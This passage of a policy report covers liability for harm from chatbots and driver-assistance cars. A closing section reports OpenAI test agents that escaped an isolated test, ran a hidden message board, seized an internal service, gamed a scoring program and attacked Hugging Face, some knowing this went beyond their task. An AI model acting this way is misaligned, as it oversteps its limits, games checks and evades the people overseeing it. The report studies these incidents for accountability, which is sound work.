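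The FTC acted under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so uncertainty about what had caused any particular death did not prevent the study. But a 6(b) study does not require companies to change their products, and it can be slow. The FTC used the same power to question social media and video companies in December 2020 and did not publish its report until September 2024.

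California acted faster. Its governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to operators of companion chatbots, meaning whoever makes them available to people in California, whether or not they trained the underlying model. An operator must have a procedure to keep its chatbot from encouraging suicide, which must include referring suicidal users to crisis services. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must disclose that it is not. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and suggest that they take a break.

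Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. They must link their injury to the violation, but the injury can be much less serious than death. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. This will be the first official annual count of its kind, although it will not record what happened to those users afterwards.

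### The state suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. In an 83-page complaint, the state's attorney general alleged that ChatGPT was a dangerous product that had contributed to mass shootings and driven users to suicide. Stan reports that the attorney general wants to hold Altman personally liable and that the penalties could run into billions of dollars. In September, the attorney general also asked for an injunction.

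On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI separately. The eight states used the same outside lawyers, and large parts of the complaints are identical. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. As evidence that the safety claims were misleading, the states cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, a broken pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and guardrails that users could easily get around. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

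The states chose a kind of claim that does not depend on what caused a particular death. The table compares it with the claims families can bring.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove about the company | What the claimant must prove about harm | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family's negligence or product liability claim | It was careless or its product was defective | This caused the death or injury | Compensation |
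| Private claim under Florida's deceptive-practices law | It committed a deceptive or unfair act | The act caused the claimant actual damages | Damages |
| State's deception claim | It made a misleading claim that would matter to consumers | Usually nothing about any individual | Penalties and injunctions |

The second row describes one of Garcia's claims. Character.AI offered characters labelled as therapists and psychologists, and Setzer had talked to one that claimed to be licensed. Conway noted that Garcia never specifically alleged that Setzer believed this, and the claim continued only because Garcia had alleged that he thought the characters were real. A state bringing a deception claim could argue that the label was likely to mislead ordinary users, without having to prove what one boy believed. Arizona and Iowa, two of the eight states, have consumer-fraud statutes that make a deceptive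 practice unlawful whether or not it misled or damaged anyone.

The size of the penalty does not depend on a death either. Florida's law allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 downloads under a misleading age rating as a violation, the maximum would be $1 billion. Companies dispute how to count violations, and judges can usually impose less.

Deception claims also make it easier to choose a defendant, because the company that made the statement has to answer for it even if others helped build the product. Such claims suit a case against OpenAI, which advertises its own product. They would have been much less useful against Google in Garcia's case, because Google's alleged role was supplying technology and money to a company that made its own promises to parents.

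Under this approach, the states still have to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading, which is difficult if a statement was too vague to test, such as a general claim to care about safety. They will need evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous in general, and OpenAI can answer with the same arguments about earlier illness it made against the Raines. If a state wants money for particular victims, it has to connect their losses to the deception. A company can also stop deceiving people by making fewer promises, without making its product any safer. An injunction requiring better age checks or safeguards would do more for children than an order to correct the advertising.

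### Whether the settlements slowed regulators

Settlements with families do not appear to have ended regulators' interest, even though they keep the companies' documents private and leave no judicial findings for others to use. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that several states began investigating the company after a wrongful death suit in 2024 and found potential violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. The suit it describes matches Garcia's. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, the month of the settlement, and Florida and the other eight states turned to OpenAI later in the year.

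Garcia also testified to a Senate committee in September 2025, alongside the Raines, and cited her own court complaint in her written statement (Garcia, 2025). At this stage the suits supplied mostly allegations and chat logs, not facts that a court had established, but that was enough to start an investigation. The states could then use their own legal powers to demand documents. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the states cited Kentucky's complaint for a count of more than 21.6 million American accounts, taken from the company's own records.

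The families' lawsuits were one of several influences on the state attorneys general. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims against OpenAI echo those the states had just settled with Meta over social media and teenagers. The attorneys general therefore had a tested strategy, and might have applied it to chatbots even if Garcia and the Raines had not sued. They also had facts from other sources, including whistleblowers and OpenAI's admissions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The Illinois account is good evidence that Garcia's case prompted the investigations of Character.AI, but there is no comparable evidence that the families' lawsuits prompted the states' suits against OpenAI.

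The settlement did leave some legal questions unanswered. Garcia's case might have established whether a company that supplies technology and money to a chatbot maker shares responsibility for the harm, which the state suits against OpenAI cannot resolve. No higher court decided whether a chatbot's output is speech, either. That question matters more for laws like SB 243 that regulate what a chatbot may produce than for the states' deception claims, because the US Constitution does not protect false advertising.

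The bankruptcy also put the company's restrictions on teenagers' chats in doubt, because the company had adopted them voluntarily and no public court order required it to keep them. On 14 October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that a buyer could reverse the restrictions. Bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits, but states can generally continue to enforce their laws. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the assets for sale included chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. In November, 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of this data, and at their urging the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman.

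The company then announced, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, and that the buyer would not receive under-18 accounts or their associated data. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain other assets. The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

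## Driver-assistance crashes and the safety regulator

Road-safety officials have dealt with blame split between software and a person for much longer than courts have dealt with chatbots. In June 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, opened its first inquiry into a car that was partly driving itself, a Tesla using Autopilot. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead while the driver supervises. Tesla issued a recall to make drivers pay more attention almost seven and a half years after the inquiry opened.

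### When driver error is also a defect

NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle breaks a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. No federal standard specifies how a driver-assistance system must keep drivers attentive, so in Autopilot's case the agency had to find a defect. A crash that was purely the driver's fault is not grounds for a recall. Lee-Jones (2026) reports in *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* that on 4 December 2026 the agency turned down a request to recall an estimated 2.2 million Teslas over claims that they could accelerate unexpectedly. The petitioner blamed an electronics flaw, but after about three and a half years NHTSA concluded that the likely cause was driver error, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake.

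Driver error does not always rule out a defect. In guidance on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) relied on a 1975 appeals court decision about General Motors trucks whose wheels had broken. GM blamed owners for overloading the trucks. The court held that a vehicle part is defective if it fails in normal operation a significant number of times, meaning more than a trivial number, and that failures caused by owners' "reasonably foreseeable" abuse count. NHTSA can consider how often the part fails, how often comparable parts fail and how dangerous a failure is. If the record of failures is bad enough, the agency does not have to find the engineering cause, so it avoids much of the difficulty that investigators of AI agents face.

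The agency must also show that the risk is unreasonable, which usually means the defect will probably contribute to a non-negligible number of future crashes. For an engine fire or a similar hazard, even a tiny number is enough.

The guidance applied these rules to cars that partly drive themselves. Under the guidance, a system may pose an unreasonable risk if it lets drivers give up control but does not allow for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take it back. NHTSA issued this non-binding guidance in September 2016, during its first Autopilot inquiry. The agency therefore already had a legal theory under which Tesla could be responsible for a crash that an attentive driver would have avoided.

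The theory does not always succeed. In March 2026 NHTSA denied a separate petition arguing that the design of Tesla's controls made it easier to press the wrong pedal.

### The inquiry that found no defect

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown died when his Tesla Model S, with Autopilot on, drove into the side of a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. Neither Brown nor the automatic emergency braking slowed the car. NHTSA opened an inquiry 52 days later and closed it on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect.

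NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) gives the reasons. The emergency braking was meant to prevent rear-end collisions, and the agency found no carmaker whose 2016 models were designed to brake for crossing traffic. The trailer should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds. His last recorded action, less than two minutes before the crash, was to raise his cruising speed to 74 mph.

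NHTSA considered foreseeable misuse, ordering Tesla to explain which kinds its engineers had expected. It learned that they had considered drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. Tesla's main safeguard was a sensor that detected hands on the steering wheel. In September 2016, Tesla also began switching Autopilot off for the rest of the drive if the driver ignored warnings. NHTSA concluded that these measures appeared to deal with the unreasonable risk. Tesla's manual said Autopilot was only for highways, but NHTSA accepted that it would work on any type of road and that the driver had to decide where to use it.

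The decision surprised some observers. Robohub's *NHTSA ODI report exonerates Tesla in fatal crash* (2017) contrasts it with a warning NHTSA had recently sent to comma.ai, a start-up developing an add-on driving system for cars. The agency had told comma.ai that saying drivers remained responsible was not enough, because some would probably misuse the product.

NHTSA also calculated that airbag-deployment crashes per mile fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer, the lane-keeping part of Autopilot. This is weak evidence that Autopilot made driving safer, because the calculation covered all miles driven, whether or not Autopilot was on. The research firm Quality Control Systems later obtained the data and reported that much of the mileage information was missing.

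The agency wrote that closing the Autopilot case did not rule out a defect, and that it would keep monitoring the issue.

### The years between the inquiries

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot order recalls or penalise companies. Because it does not have to decide who is legally liable, it can list as many causes as it finds. In September 2017 it attributed the Williston crash to the truck driver's failure to give way, Brown's overreliance on Autopilot, and a design that let him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system on an unsuitable road. It asked carmakers to prevent such systems from operating on roads they were not designed for and to find better ways of detecting inattention. It asked NHTSA to check that they had done so.

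In February 2020, after investigating another driver's death in Mountain View, California, the NTSB asked NHTSA to assess whether foreseeable misuse of Autopilot posed an unreasonable risk. In comments on a 2020 NHTSA proposal, the NTSB drew on four crashes it had investigated between May 2016 and March 2019, three of them fatal. Its list of basic safety issues still included driver monitoring, limits on where such systems can operate, and NHTSA's enforcement against defects.

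NHTSA began a new inquiry in August 2021 after 11 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot or its cruise control hit vehicles at scenes with emergency responders. The table shows how long each stage took.

| Date | Event | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2016 | Brown dies near Williston | – |
| 28 June 2016 | NHTSA opens its first inquiry | 52 days |
| 19 January 2017 | NHTSA closes it without finding a defect | 7 months |
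| August 2021 | NHTSA opens a second inquiry | 4 years 7 months |
| 8 June 2022 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis | 10 months |
| 12 December 2023 | Tesla recalls 2,031,220 cars | 18 months |
| 25 April 2024 | NHTSA closes the second inquiry, citing foreseeable misuse, and opens another into the recall | 4 months |

The recall came seven years and seven months after Brown's death. NHTSA had no open defect inquiry into Autopilot for about 60% of that time, so slow investigations account for less than half of the delay.

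### How inattention became a design problem

For the second inquiry, NHTSA examined 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains that the agency set aside 489 of them because it had too little data, the other vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.

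Foreseeable misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 of the crashes, all fatal. In the 2017 report, NHTSA treated the seven seconds that Brown had to react as evidence against him. By 2024 it had 211 crashes in which the driver could have reacted in time, and it treated them as evidence against Tesla. One inattentive driver may just be careless, but if many drivers of the same car fail in the same way, a regulator can reasonably ask what the car does to encourage it.

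NHTSA concluded that Autopilot was easy to switch on and did so much of the driving that it inspired more confidence than rival systems, while its checks on drivers' attention were weak. The agency wrote that this gap "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes." It could reach this conclusion without claiming that the drivers were blameless or working out how much of each crash was Tesla's fault.

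The closing report does not compare Autopilot's crashes per mile with those of other cars, so it is not evidence that Autopilot caused more crashes than it prevented. The defect standard did not require that comparison. No court tested the agency's reasoning, because Tesla agreed to a recall. In its recall filing, Tesla acknowledged that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, but said it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was acting to resolve the investigation.

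### After the recall

The remedy was a software update with stronger warnings and controls, which Tesla could send to cars over the internet. By January 2026 it had reached 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of those recalled, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), on the day it closed the main investigation. Cars with the update had by then been in 20 crashes. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) reports that NHTSA also tested updated cars with the camera that watches the driver covered, and found no difference in when the warnings began.

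The agency has since turned to Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that can also handle city streets but still requires a driver to supervise. In October 2024 the agency began investigating crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility. By March 2026, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) listed nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the agency had upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can seek a recall. The upgrade took 17 months, compared with 10 in the second Autopilot inquiry.

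In October 2025 NHTSA opened another inquiry, into 2.88 million Teslas, after reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) counts 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In both cases, NHTSA is asking whether the software itself drives badly or fails to warn in time, and how well it keeps drivers alert.

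Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so there is no driver to blame for a crash. Tesla put a small number into commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), opened the same day, concerns whether Tesla certified the cars properly, including whether it was entitled to treat some federal standards as inapplicable. With no one at the controls, the regulator faces a more ordinary question, whether the manufacturer followed the rules. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 goes further by making a company answerable in advance for how such a car drives.

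### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, between the two inquiries, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee settled with the victims and was not a defendant when their claims against Tesla went to trial. The plaintiffs alleged three design faults, which Tesla (2025) summarised when it asked the judge to overturn the verdict: Autopilot worked on a road it was not designed for, it did not make McGee pay enough attention, and the automatic braking did not respond to a vehicle parked off the road. Nineteen months before the crash, the NTSB had asked carmakers to fix the first two.

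Tesla replied that McGee alone caused the crash. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that holding it liable would discourage carmakers from adding safety features. Its best argument was that even if stricter monitoring would have stopped many drivers from looking away, it might not have stopped McGee from reaching for a phone he had just dropped. The plaintiffs' answer on road restrictions is stronger, since Autopilot would have been off if Tesla had confined it to suitable highways.

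On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Reuters (2025) reported compensatory damages of $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and punitive damages of $200 million against Tesla. Under Florida's version of comparative fault, Tesla does not have to cover McGee's share of the compensatory damages. The jury's split did not reduce the punitive damages, because they are a penalty for Tesla's own conduct. Tesla therefore owed $243 million, almost twice the victims' entire loss. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million.

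Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. In most states, a plaintiff who was mostly to blame recovers nothing, so a jury that finds Autopilot badly designed may award a large sum to a bystander but nothing to a driver's family.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby group, lists the case as pending. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive damages have no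 legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the verdict against Tesla or at least limit punitive damages to three times the company's share of the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The limit would reduce Tesla's total to about $170 million. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

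The verdict came 20 months after the recall, so it cannot have caused the recall. But NHTSA waited until it had hundreds of crashes before acting, while a jury could act on a single crash.

### The Tempe crash

Preliminary findings on the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in March 2018 already pointed to several causes. The NTSB's final report, in November 2019, gave the probable cause as the inattention of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers, and doing too little about their tendency to relax when the automation seems to be working. The software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification of her and was not designed to expect pedestrians outside crossings. The report also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk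 while impaired by drugs, and poor oversight of the testing by Arizona's transport department.

Prosecutors charged only the driver, Rafaela Vasquez. In March 2019 Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case against Uber, announced that there was no basis for holding the company criminally liable. She gave little explanation, but the evidence against Vasquez was clearly more direct. The police had video of her looking down and records of a television programme streaming to her phone. Uber's failures were spread over many decisions by engineers and managers, and a prosecutor would have had to show that they amounted to a crime. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. Her case is a strong example of Elish's moral crumple zone, though the NTSB also considered her inattention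 the main cause.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state eight days after the crash, before either result was known. He could do this without a finding of fault because the state controlled that permission. But Arizona kept its permissive rules, and other companies continued testing there. The NTSB later recommended that the state require companies to submit safety plans before testing.

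The federal response was slower. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require developers to submit safety assessments, but NHTSA kept them voluntary. A bill on self-driving cars stalled in the Senate in 2018. NHTSA did not order companies to report crashes involving automated driving until June 2021, more than three years after Herzberg's death.

### Other reasons for the delay

Split blame does not fully explain why the Autopilot recall took so long, because NHTSA's legal standard allowed for it. The agency's 2017 decision depended on a judgement that Tesla's safeguards were adequate, which was defensible at the time. The penalty for ignoring warnings was four months old, and only 43,781 cars were under investigation. The eventual recall covered 46 times as many cars, and by then there were far more crashes in which to see a pattern. These differences explain why a recall would have been difficult in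 2017, but not why NHTSA took until 2021 to look again when the NTSB had published its first recommendations in 2017.

A staff shortage may have slowed the investigations once they were open. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2023 that NHTSA's defects office was missing its own deadlines. That office handles every carmaker's case, so a shortage would also delay inquiries in which blame was clear.

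Tesla's cooperation was a recurring problem. In the first inquiry, NHTSA used subpoenas to get crash data. In the second, it sent Tesla a letter requesting information in July 2023, almost two years after the inquiry began (NHTSA, 2024). In May 2024 the agency gave Tesla until 1 July to supply data on the recall or face fines of up to $135.8 million, NBC DFW reported. In the visibility inquiry, Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. Tesla did not report a fatal November 2023 crash until June 2024, and began work on a software change the day after reporting it.

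Electrek reports something similar in the *Benavides* case, where the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Unclear blame and poor cooperation reinforce each other because the manufacturer holds the records that would show what the car and the driver were each doing. But Tesla's conduct cannot explain the years when NHTSA had no inquiry open and asked for little.

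Political leadership seems a better explanation for that gap. NHTSA had no Senate-confirmed head from January 2017 to May 2022, and nearly all of the time between the two inquiries fell within Donald Trump's first presidency. The new inquiry opened seven months after Joe Biden took office. But the agency closed the first inquiry under Barack Obama, on his last full day in office. In February 2025 a cost-cutting office led by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, dismissed some of the NHTSA staff who worked on automated vehicles. NHTSA has kept investigating Tesla since then, opening the red-light inquiry and upgrading the visibility case, but it might have moved faster with more people.

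A crash involving Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, offers a rough comparison under the same agency and law. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The human driver, who fled, shared the blame for her injuries, but nobody was at the wheel of the Cruise car. NHTSA opened an inquiry two weeks later, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars 36 days after the crash.

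This is consistent with the idea that recalls take longer when there is a human driver to blame, but the cases differ in other ways. California had already suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding video of the crash. Cruise had also taken its cars off the road, so it had little to lose from a recall, while Tesla had two million customers using a feature it advertised heavily.

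## Investigations of AI agents that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI had trained the models and ran the test on its own computers, so, like Cruise, it had no user or customer to blame. The dispute is over whether the models failed or the people managing them did.

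### Nine weeks of warnings

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. It ran the test in an environment it meant to isolate from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The table is based on the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
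|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave notes for one another, which grow into an unauthorised message board, and reach the internet. Around 26 May an internal team notices some of this | Does not shut anything down |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Another alert leads to evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service | Takes the service offline, fixes known weaknesses and restarts the tests on 7 July |
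| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet again and, from 11 July, break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems | Does not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19–21 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in | Stops the test, tells Hugging Face and announces its role |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI finds one more copy of the main model's family still running | Shuts down the models involved, the last on 29 July |

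Staff who investigated the June alert found that agents were using an internal service as a message board, which was a reason not to restart the tests. But according to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not know that the board existed or understand why it mattered.

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that it escalated early warnings poorly. It had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not using it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying this incident.

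Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some of the test's tasks were impossible. The agents had found a way to produce the answers without solving the tasks, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check their method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that this was outside their assignment and went ahead. OpenAI also published messages from agents that refused to take part.

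METR's review covers only part of what happened. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything not already public. The reviewers did not examine the May incidents, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that, while drafting, it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again, but it stood by its conclusions. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has also not published the instructions it gave the agents. As a result, nearly everything known about the managers' decisions comes from OpenAI, although outsiders have studied the agents' behaviour closely.

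Other cases have come to light since. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares the attack with a case in which Anthropic's model Claude broke out of a test environment after a simulated user told it to. Claude did not go on to hack anyone else. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by late September, leading AI companies were examining tens of thousands of possible security incidents involving agents. That figure includes possible incidents of any severity, so it gives little idea of the harm.

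### The dispute over the word "rogue"

News reports such as CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* soon described the model as "rogue". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about agents that can take "dangerous actions that no human directed."

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) object to calling AI agents "misaligned" or "rogue" in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that a model has no intentions of its own and that its actions result from human decisions. In a report published at Princeton University, they propose the term "AI model hazards" for ordinary failures of technical and operational safeguards, for which the law can hold a company accountable. They warn that an investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved may end up building the company's defence.

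Authorities should therefore enforce existing laws and first examine the company's choices. They would ask who decided to run the test without monitoring, why staff let it continue in June and who approved the restart in July. They would also want to hear from employees who objected. Nguyen and colleagues note that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

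OpenAI's own experiments give this view some support. After the incident, the company found that its models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI chose to leave these out, which made the test much more dangerous. But Nguyen and colleagues' further claim that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled is too strong, because OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about on 5 and 6 July and agents had found others by 8 July.

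Some analysts see that ability as the main danger. CNAS (2026), a Washington security policy think tank, wrote a week after the disclosure that models' capabilities were growing faster than companies' ability to control them, and that companies might not report the incidents they did find. IAPS concludes that governments should regulate how companies use powerful models internally before release. No federal rule requires companies to report on such models or incidents involving them, although California's SB 53 requires large developers to report some serious incidents to the state.

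METR wants independent researchers to trace the causes of such behaviour in a model's training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, researchers would search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour, and might remove parts of the data to test whether the behaviour changed. Regulators could not find these causes by subpoenaing managers' emails or imposing a fine.

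The two policies are compatible, and each covers a weakness in the other. Enforcement usually begins after someone has been harmed, so it would miss a laboratory whose agents behaved just as badly but happened not to reach anyone else. Rules aimed at capable models can reach that laboratory, but they can also burden companies that did nothing wrong. This nearly happened within a week of the disclosure. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how the argument turned to models that anyone can download, because these may soon have similar abilities and their safeguards are easier to remove. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others signed a letter urging the US government not to ban them. OpenAI's agents had not used such a model, and Hugging Face said it had needed one to detect the attack after a closed model refused to help.

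Calling AI agents rogue can help or hurt a company in court, depending on the law. American courts have long held keepers of wild animals strictly liable for injuries the animals cause. If courts treated AI agents the same way, calling them uncontrollable would strengthen the case against OpenAI. In a negligence claim, OpenAI could argue that nobody could have foreseen the attack, but the warnings since May weaken that argument. Calling the agents rogue helps most under laws that require knowledge or intent. At a Senate hearing in late September, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation (Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). OpenAI intended its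 agents to attack software inside the test, but there is no public evidence that anyone there intended them to attack Hugging Face.

### Congress and the states

Politicians mostly blamed the company, even when they used the word "rogue". On 9 September Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate homeland security subcommittee, opened an investigation. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions and asked for answers by 1 October. Hawley said it was reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour. But he also extended the investigation to "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products" (quoted by CyberScoop), a far larger subject than OpenAI's decision to restart a test.

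The same day, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, sent OpenAI a separate letter about agents "going rogue" (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He asked for a list of every earlier incident and used the case to promote his bill to require independent audits. Representative Greg Casar, also a Democrat, asked about possible negligence. OpenAI replied on 31 August. In a second letter, the Office of Representative Casar called the reply insufficient because the company had not released its logs. Casar blamed both security errors by OpenAI and flaws in software it had obtained from another company.

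The attorneys general of 15 states acted first, writing to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" a model without reasonable controls and might have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws. They told the company to preserve its records and not to punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop this kind of test until it could show that it could run them safely.

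The attorneys general believed the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal an answer key. METR later concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn about the scorer, so the attorneys general's account of the motive was wrong or at least incomplete. This did not affect the letter's demands, which were based on what OpenAI had failed to prevent.

Several states have gone further. According to Nguyen and colleagues, by early November Alabama, California and Montana had opened separate inquiries, California's attorney general had served a subpoena, and Florida had taken court action. Eight states sued OpenAI over its safety claims on 14 October, and six of them had also signed the August letter.

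Florida made the most drastic request. On 28 September its attorney general, who was already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, asked a court to temporarily stop the company from developing its technology further. A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the state is likely to win its case, would otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair, and can show that an injunction would serve the public interest. The incident helps the state argue that the technology is dangerous, but it helps less with the other requirements, because the state would have to explain why it needs to halt development in general when stricter controls on testing might be enough. No court appears to have granted the request by early December.

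### The Federal Trade Commission

On 30 September, news outlets reported that the FTC was formally investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the investigation reportedly covers controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents left their test environments.

This was a change for the FTC, which had been cautious about regulating AI. In December 2025 it set aside its earlier order against Rytr, a company whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC has signalled that it will not impose broad restrictions on AI tools just because someone might misuse them. In April 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told lawmakers that the agency should not become the overall regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*).

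In an interview at a Reuters event in Austin, Texas, on 25 September, Ferguson was asked about OpenAI's report to Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government website. He said he would resist the idea that agents "break loose" or have wills of their own. In many such cases, he said, audit trails show that somebody had instructed the agent to do what it did. He added that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct." The first-hand source is the video of the event, which Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (2026) quotes at length.

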